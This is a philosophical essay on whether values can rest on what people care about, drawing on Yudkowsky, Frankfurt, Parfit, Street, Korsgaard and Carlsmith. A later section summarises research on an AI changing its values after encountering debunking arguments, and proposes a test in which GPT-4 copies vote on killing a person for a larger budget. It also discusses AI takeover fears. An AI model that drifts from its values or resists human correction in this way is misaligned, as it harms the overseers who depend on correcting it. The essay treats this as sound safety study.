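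A believer in objective morality can fairly reply that the computer isn't reasoning, and that the question is whether all minds that reason *well* would end up with the same values. Arithmetic also differs from ethics because an engineer who gets her sums wrong may build a bridge that falls down, whereas a paperclip maker with no interest in human happiness could succeed at everything it tries to do. So the comparison shows that a claim can be sound without persuading everyone, but not that our values are sound.

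His story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is a better test of the idea. It concerns creatures who care only about whether a heap contains a prime number of pebbles, though they don't know that this is their standard. They can tell whether a small heap is correct, but they argue about large ones. A leader named Biko declared that 91 was correct, and his followers built many heaps of that size, some of them great works of art. Over several centuries the best-educated came to think he had been wrong, and all of these heaps were scattered, including Biko's original, in which every pebble was a different gemstone. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. A philosopher ended it by displaying a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. The creatures found this very persuasive but apparently couldn't say why. 1,957 is not prime, because it equals 103 × 19.

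The pebble-sorters have no further reason for wanting correct heaps, yet they can make mistakes about which heaps are correct, and can learn from them. The number 91 was never prime, whatever Biko's followers believed. The Heap Relativists, some of the pebble-sorters' philosophers, are therefore wrong to conclude from changes in opinion that there is nothing to be right or wrong about. Similarly, Anna could find out that she had been wrong about how dogs should live, or about which of her own values mattered most to her, even if she could never give a reason for caring about dogs that would impress a pebble-sorter.

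The Heap Relativists are right on one point, that an artificial intelligence might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. Most of the other creatures find it absurd that a mind the size of a planet could be so stupid. One reader of the story replied that a very intelligent machine would easily see that the creatures were talking about primes. That is true, but the machine could understand this and still make heaps of 8.

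Another problem is whether to use our standard or the pebble-sorters'. Yudkowsky says we should use ours because it is right, not merely because it is ours. He thinks the word "right", as people use it, already refers to things like fairness, mercy and the welfare of beings that can feel. The pebble-sorters' own word, which he writes as "p-right", refers to prime heaps. Both species could agree that a heap of 19 is p-right and that saving a child's life is right, even though they want different things.

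He gives a more familiar example, in which five people come across a pie in the woods and one of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have all of it. Even if nobody can ever convince him otherwise, the others treat him fairly if they give him a fifth of the pie, because "fair" doesn't mean "whatever Dennis will agree to".

A pebble-sorter could make the same speech, changing "right" to "p-right" throughout. The reader who expected the machine to recognise primes also objected that there is "no particular reason to use that computation instead of some other". Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry but doesn't think it should make us neutral. A mind with no standards would find nothing wrong with either species, and would have no reason to recommend growth as a compromise. When Ben calls Anna's liking arbitrary, he is relying on a standard of his own, perhaps that a good reason should appeal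 to every mind. Anna can ask why she should accept that standard. She may accept part of it if she wants to be fair to people who see things differently, but then she is using one of her values to correct another, like a man who enjoys mocking people but wishes he didn't.

The theory is weakest where it relies on the word "we", because human beings also disagree with each other about mercy and fairness. If two people still wanted very different things after thinking as carefully as they could, they might mean different things by "right", and they couldn't use Yudkowsky's account to decide who should give way. The account wouldn't help if people and pebble-sorters wanted the same galaxy either, and they would have to divide it or fight over it.

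### Caring as a source of reasons

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt reached a similar conclusion by thinking about love. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he argues that things often become valuable to us because we love them, and that we don't have to see their value first. His main example is his own children, whom he loved before he could have known what they would be like. His love did not come from comparing them with other children and finding that they had more merit.

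Once a person loves something, the love gives him reasons. If his daughter is ill at three in the morning, he has a reason to get up, and he doesn't have to derive it from a theory about the usefulness of healthy children. Frankfurt argues similarly that to decide how to live, a person needs a way of telling better lives from worse ones, but he can't choose one without already caring about some things more than others. He therefore has to begin by finding out what he does care about. If Frankfurt is right, Ben can't have started with no preferences and discovered that growth matters most.

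Frankfurt also distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. If you want an ice cream, you needn't mind when the desire passes. If you care about your garden, you also want to go on caring, and you would be sorry to lose interest. Love, in his account, is a kind of caring that doesn't accept substitutes, so a father won't exchange his son for a cleverer boy.

People also can't stop loving by deciding to. If Ben offered Anna a million pounds to stop loving her brother by noon, she could take the money and never speak to her brother again, but she couldn't stop loving him on demand. This is a good answer to the charge of whim, because people can usually drop a whim whenever they like. It is a weaker justification, since addicts can't drop their cravings at will either. Frankfurt would say that many addicts wish to be free of their craving, while a loving father doesn't wish to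 be free of his love. That distinction helps, but a contented addict would pass the same test.

This account suits family life better than it suits a general liking for puppies. Anna may love her own dog and refuse to exchange it for another. But if she just likes puppies, one will do as well as another, and she may like them only as other people like ice cream. She could test this by imagining a drug that would painlessly remove the liking. If she would take it as soon as dog food became expensive, Ben can reasonably give her preference little weight. He has reason to give it much more if she would see no longer caring about dogs as a real loss.

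Other philosophers think love does have reasons. Niko Kolodny argued in 2003 that a parent's reason for loving his daughter is that she is his daughter. This is probably closer to how most parents would put it, but it doesn't help Ben, because the relationship can be a reason without contributing to growth. If Ben asked why the relationship should count, the parent might have nothing to add.

### Bad ends

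A man who enjoys hearing puppies whimper can also say he wants this for its own sake, and the argument about chains of reasons applies to him as much as to Anna. The argument shows that a value can do without further support, but not that all such values are equally good. Frankfurt accepts a similar limit. He thinks love gives people's lives a purpose, but that a person can love something wholeheartedly and still be wicked.

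We can criticise the man without asking what his pleasure is for, because it depends on making an animal suffer. Nearly everyone cares about that suffering, possibly including the man himself when he thinks about it. We can also ask whether a value rests on a false belief, or whether its holder would keep it if she knew more. Anna's liking for puppies mostly passes these tests. But puppies eat meat, so if she wanted trillions of them and also cared about other animals, she would have to think about where the meat came from.

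"I like puppies" also leaves open how many puppies there should be. It is a reason to have some, but people also want hospitals, and the same money can't pay for both. Ben could accept everything Anna has said and still object that puppies cost too much. This would be a better objection than calling her preference arbitrary, because she could check the figures. He could also defend growth on her terms, since a richer civilisation could afford more puppies. They would then disagree only about when to stop saving.

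## Objections to resting values on what people happen to like

Anna's defence of puppies begins with the fact that she cares about them. Some philosophers object that people should care about things because those things are good, and that a thing doesn't become good because somebody cares about it. If these philosophers are right, there may be good reasons to want puppies, but Anna's liking them isn't one.

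### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. In an interview, Parfit (1995) said that this man would choose great agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday. Parfit thought this quite irrational, because the agony being much worse is a reason not to prefer it, and its falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

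The case is awkward for Anna because the man could defend himself much as she did. He understands what agony is like, his indifference isn't a whim, and if asked for a further reason, he can answer that reasons have to stop somewhere. If all of a person's reasons come from what he cares about now, then on Monday this man seems to have no reason to avoid the agony.

Parfit thought the reason comes from what agony is like. Parfit (2001) distinguished what a person has reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for him to do, which depends on his beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump. Similarly, the man has a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony even though he doesn't care about it.

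This is a form of realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitude to them. A realist can defend happiness and love without mentioning that people like them. If competition produced descendants who felt nothing for their children and didn't miss it, Anna could say that this was terrible by her standards, but a realist could say that the descendants themselves had lost something good and were wrong not to mind. A realist could also count a puppy's enjoyment of chasing a ball as good, even in a world where nobody liked dogs.

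But a person can be a realist about any value. A follower of Land could say that intelligence is the one true end and that Anna is mistaken, and the two would then need some way to find out who was right. An X-ray can show a vet a broken leg, but no instrument can detect the goodness of love. Realists usually answer that we recognise such truths by careful thought, as we do in mathematics, but mathematicians can check each other's proofs. If two careful people still disagree about love and growth after years of thought, a realist has to say that at least one of them is missing something, and may be unable to tell which. Parfit took this problem seriously, and hoped that people would agree if they knew the facts and reasoned well enough.

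The philosopher Sharon Street, who thinks that value depends on attitudes, defended Parfit's imaginary man in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She argues that he seems less obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. Perhaps he starts to care about pain at midnight, when Tuesday begins. On Monday he books a painful operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it, almost as if someone else occupied his body once a week. Or perhaps he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. This version of the man, whom Street calls Indy, feels the surgeon's knife but remains calm, like a Buddhist monk who has learned to detach himself from pain. Since Indy doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, it is hard to say what mistake he is making.

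In the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell answers that Indy doesn't really care what day it is. In a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice that pain had stopped bothering him and conclude that it must be Tuesday. Chappell therefore offers him a different choice, between intense suffering on Tuesday, from a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

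This is a fair test, and most people would probably agree with Chappell about the result. But someone who rests value on attitudes can point out that the man in the machine will desperately want his suffering to stop. If a person can have reasons based on what he will want, as well as what he wants now, the man has a reason to choose Wednesday. The case is much harder for those who count only present attitudes.

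Anna claimed that caring about something can give a person a reason. Parfit's case of the man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays suggests that a person can have a reason without caring, and both could be true. Agony might be bad whatever anyone thinks of it, while puppies are worth having partly because Anna likes them. Parfit himself denied that desires give us reasons in the way Anna supposes, but this case doesn't show that they don't.

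### The Darwinian dilemma

Evolutionary debunking is the argument that a value loses its authority once we see that natural selection gave it to us for reasons unrelated to its truth. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives a well-known version, which she directs at realists:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value.
2. If some truths about value hold whatever our attitudes, then either selection pushed our ancestors towards those truths or it had nothing to do with them.
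3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our values are probably mistaken, because selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce.
4. If it did push them towards the truth, this was presumably because those who could recognise the truth left more descendants. But a better explanation of our values doesn't mention such truths at all.
5. Realists must therefore accept either that most of our values are probably mistaken or a poor scientific explanation. Street concludes that we should give up realism.

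For the first step, Street points to beliefs shared by very different societies, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and should return a favour. Creatures who believed the opposite would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others who have groomed them. Selection probably acted on simple feelings, such as the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks, rather than directly on judgements that people put into words. Our ancestors later built judgements on feelings like these. If we had evolved more like lions, men might sometimes feel that killing another man's babies was right. Street acknowledges that her evolutionary story is partly speculative, and that culture and reasoning have also shaped our values.

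To support the third step, Street imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. He would arrive only by luck. Similarly, if selection had fixed our answers to ten yes-or-no questions about value as if by tossing a coin for each, the chance of getting at least eight right would be about 5%. A realist might reply that people have had thousands of years to correct their answers by thinking. Street answers that we can judge one value only by relying on others. If they are all unreliable, checking one against the others is not a reliable way to correct it.

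The fourth step depends on comparing two explanations of why mothers feel that they must feed their babies. The first is that a mother with this feeling would usually have raised more children than one without it, whether or not feeding babies is good. The feeling links a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. The second explanation, that mothers recognised a truth about value, adds nothing to the first.

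Someone who rests value on attitudes doesn't have this problem. Street thinks nothing was valuable before there were creatures who valued things. The account of how we came to love our children is then part of the account of how they came to matter, so there is no coincidence to explain. People can still be wrong. For example, a man who thinks foreigners deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that belief after checking it against everything else he values. On the problem of coincidence, Anna is in a stronger position than a realist, including one who regards growth as the one true end.

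Realists have several replies. Artiga argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015) that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), David Enoch suggests that selection could have led us towards the truth indirectly. If survival is generally good, then creatures selected to value what helps them survive will value many things that really are good, even if none of them has ever recognised a truth about value.

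Enoch has to assume that survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. But as Street herself points out, nobody can test all their values at once without relying on any of them. Her argument makes realism less attractive, because a realist needs an extra assumption that she can do without, but it does not show that the assumption is false.

Realists often use pain as their best example of something that is bad whatever anyone thinks. Street replies by asking whether disliking the sensation is part of what pain is. After certain drugs or operations, patients sometimes report that they still have the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. If pain is only the sensation, it is hard to see why it is bad for these patients, let alone for someone who has taken a drug that makes him enjoy it. If pain includes the dislike, its badness depends on an attitude.

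A realist can accept that being in pain includes disliking it, and claim only that pain is bad whatever the sufferer believes about it. The man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would still be making a mistake, because he will hate the agony when it comes. The two sides then agree about nearly every actual pain, and their remaining disagreement is partly about what to call "realism".

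### Debunking and the values of machines

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask what these arguments mean for people choosing the values of a very capable AI. In their example, if you learned that someone had given you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, you should stop trusting that belief, even though it might be true. If all our values were equally suspect, engineers would have no idea which ones to give a machine.

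Dale and Saad think arguments against all our values at once are arguably the least plausible, but narrower arguments can still matter. For example, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not concern for everyone's welfare. Others use a similar argument against our preference for our own species.

Engineers may not be able to avoid the question by giving a machine whatever values people happen to have, because those people may want the machine to consider good evidence, including evidence about where their values came from. Someone also has to decide whose preferences count, and an inherited bias might lead us to leave out animals or digital minds. Street's view that value depends on attitudes doesn't fully solve the problem either. Someone who learns where a value came from may drop it because of other things she cares about. The view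 is also itself a belief, so one can ask whether evolution has distorted it too.

A machine might also come across a debunking argument after its makers had finished testing it, and change its values. They could try to keep such arguments from it, but a clever machine might notice the gap and conclude that they were hiding something important. Training it to accept only good debunking arguments could go wrong too. Dale and Saad suggest that a machine might learn to reject favouritism towards our own species because it grew out of tribal feelings, and then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

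They recommend that machines err on the side of changing their values too little, and that people be able to correct them later. A bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe machine dangerous, and a good response would not fix a machine that was already dangerous. They propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed.

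For example, they suggest training three copies of the language model GPT-4 to hold different moral views. Researchers would show the copies invented evidence that our belief that premature death is bad has an evolutionary origin unconnected to any moral truth. The copies would then vote, as a parliament, on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one copy voted against the killing.

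If each member had an independent 10% chance of falling for a bad argument, the chance of all three falling for it would be one in a thousand. But copies of one model have learned from the same text, so an argument that persuades one may well persuade the others, and the chance could be close to 10%. Dale and Saad therefore want members that differ in design and training as well as in opinion. They also acknowledge that doing nothing is not always safe, for instance when driving on a motorway. A machine that is slow to change will keep our bad values as well as our good ones, so people would need to be able to correct it in practice.

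### Ends that depend on means

Anna's argument also relies on a distinction between wanting something as an end and wanting it as a means. In "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that people confuse this with the distinction between things that are good in themselves and things that get their goodness from somewhere else. One of her examples is a beautifully enamelled frying pan. Someone may want it partly for its own sake, but only because it can also be used for cooking, so its value depends on its usefulness but isn't limited to it.

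Drawing on Kant, Korsgaard suggests that most good things are good because people rationally choose them. On this view, Anna can want puppies for their own sake without claiming that they would be good in a universe where nobody cared about them.

In "Rethinking Intrinsic Value" (1998), Shelly Kagan argues that something can be valuable for its own sake because of its connection to other things. His example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. We would not value another pen from the same box in the same way, even if it wrote equally well. Kagan adds that even usefulness can help to make something valuable for its own sake. A farmer may admire her sheepdog for its skill at herding, and still admire it after she has sold the sheep. Someone could similarly admire a growing economy for what it can do, but that would be a strange reason to stop it from ever doing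 those things.

The American philosopher John Dewey went further, and objected to fixing ends before thinking about means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he borrows a comic story by Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. After that, they burn down a house whenever they want roast pork. They would see nothing wrong with this if they judged the end without considering the loss of the house. Dewey thought people should treat an end as a proposal, and revise it as they learn what it takes to achieve and what it leads to.

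Anna might want five puppies but change her mind after walking one in the rain at six every morning for a month. Dewey would likewise expect a government that wants the fastest possible growth to reconsider if it learned that this left people with nothing to enjoy. When he wrote in 1920 that growth is the only moral end, he meant the continuing development of people's abilities and experience, not growth in output.

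Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that ends and means are different kinds of thing. He asks us to imagine sorting genes into "terminal genes", which evolution passes on for their own sake, and instrumental genes, which help it pass on the terminal ones. The genes for chlorophyll in plants hardly ever change, but only because they evolved early and many later genes now depend on them. Their stability might make them look terminal, but evolution would replace them with something better if it easily could.

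Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. A child starts with a few vague wants and finds ways to satisfy them. Some of these ways become wants themselves, which lead to others. A value we call terminal may just be one that is hard to change because so much else depends on it.

If Ngo is right, Shulman's Eudaimonians would find it difficult to pursue growth first and live well later, as they planned, because they might come to want growth for its own sake in the meantime. Ngo welcomes such changes, since new goals may satisfy the old ones and add something richer. But suppose a charity for stray dogs hires fundraisers and lawyers, and 20 years later its staff care more about income and reputation than about dogs. The founders might accept this in exchange for becoming large, but they presumably would have prevented it if they could have done so without giving anything up.

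Ngo's account also doesn't fit all our wants. Plenty of people do a job for years without coming to love it, and some love a song the first time they hear it. Ends and means still differ in practice, because people drop a means once they learn it doesn't work, as the brother would drop the penicillin.

So the puppy claim still holds, but in a less simple form. Anna's fondness for dogs may have begun with one that guarded the house, and it may depend on conditions or change as she learns more. But we can still ask how much of it would remain if machines did everything useful that dogs do. If she now spends £100 a month on her dog and would then still be willing to spend £60, most of her wanting doesn't depend on those uses, even if she could never separate the two exactly. That is enough for her to deny that she wants puppies only for what they contribute to growth.

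### Someone who doesn't like puppies

Suppose Anna's neighbour Dan finds dogs noisy and dirty, and neither of them has any facts wrong. She may find that he already cares about lonely old people having company, which some of them get from dogs. This would give him a reason to support dog ownership, but only until something else kept them company better. She could also invite him to spend an afternoon with a puppy. He might come to like it, as people sometimes come to like music that nobody could have argued them into liking.

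If Dan still doesn't like dogs, he and Anna can bargain. Suppose the town has two empty fields, one by the river and one walled. Anna wants them for dogs and Dan wants them for quiet gardens. She values the river field at 100 and the walled field at 60, while he values them at 40 and 90. If they tossed a coin for both fields, Anna would get 80 on average and Dan 65. If she takes the river field and he takes the walled one, she gets 100 and he gets 90, and neither has to persuade the other that dogs or gardens matter more.

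Sometimes there is enough room to satisfy conflicting preferences. In a future with billions of galaxies, Anna's descendants could have as many dogs as they liked, and Dan's could live a million light-years from the nearest dog. This wouldn't satisfy Dan if he thought that keeping pets was wrong everywhere. It also wouldn't fully satisfy an agent that wanted to turn all matter into paperclips, but such an agent might still agree to share. If it had an even chance of winning a war that destroyed a tenth of everything, it would get 45% on average by fighting, so it should prefer a guaranteed half. With a 99% chance of winning, it would expect about 89% and have little reason to accept half. Bargaining therefore protects only those who have some power or something to offer, which puppies don't.

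People also disagree with their former selves and with their children. Anna's great-grandchildren, for example, may not like dogs. If she wanted puppies only for as long as someone enjoyed them, as Korsgaard's distinction allows, a future with neither dogs nor dog-lovers need not be a loss by her standards. It would be a loss if she also wanted people to remain able to love animals. She may also care how the change came about. She could accept it if her great-grandchildren got to know dogs and preferred cats, but object if employers had copied only workers who had no pets to distract them.

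### Whether people should fear each other's values

Many people fear very powerful AI because its values might differ from ours. In the essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the same reasoning should make us fear each other. The reasoning starts from Yudkowsky's claim that losing even one human value could ruin the future. Two sets of values may lead to the same choices in ordinary life, but to very different ones when somebody with enormous power pursues them as far as possible.

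For example, two volunteers at a dog shelter might agree about everything that happens there, even though one wants as many contented dogs as possible and the other wants dogs to be as happy as possible on average. If each had a galaxy, the first might fill it with trillions of small dogs dozing in boxes, while the second might devote it to making a single dog extremely happy.

People with different values might not come to agree by thinking harder, because events don't expose an unusual aim as a mistake in the way that a bridge collapse exposes an engineer's miscalculation. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of happy lives inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky treats as disasters. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so two people could have exactly the same tastes and still want different futures.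 Taken to its limit, the reasoning would lead people to trust nobody else with the future, or even themselves a year from now, after a book or a love affair had changed them slightly.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do much better with the universe than a paperclip maker would, and he doubts several of the premises. One way to avoid the conclusion would be to show that people's values would become similar enough if they reflected on them. This is more plausible for people than for machines, because people have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown these similarities to be enough.

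He suggests that much of the danger depends on assuming a single agent with complete power. People have never all had the same values. They live together partly because laws, rivals and the need for each other's help stop any one person from imposing their ideals on the rest. On this view, making AI safe depends partly on keeping power balanced, as well as on giving machines good values.

A balance of power would not be enough by itself. Carlsmith imagines a world of competing machines, some wanting staples and others thumbtacks. Even if none could rule the rest, the world might contain nothing that people care about. People who want happiness and family life to continue need enough power to protect them, though they don't need to control everything.

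One reader objected that if adding powerful beings with different values always made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us too. The average person in a world of 8 billion has a tenth of the share of power they would have in a world of 800 million, but few people would prefer the smaller world for that reason.

This is a good reply to anyone who fears every difference in values. But new people have roughly the same abilities as those already here, and they need others to work and trade with. The machines that worry Yudkowsky would be so powerful that people would have almost nothing to offer them. The reader accepted that things could go very badly if AIs were warlike or united against humans, and agreed with Carlsmith that people could expect poor treatment if every powerful being were indifferent to them.
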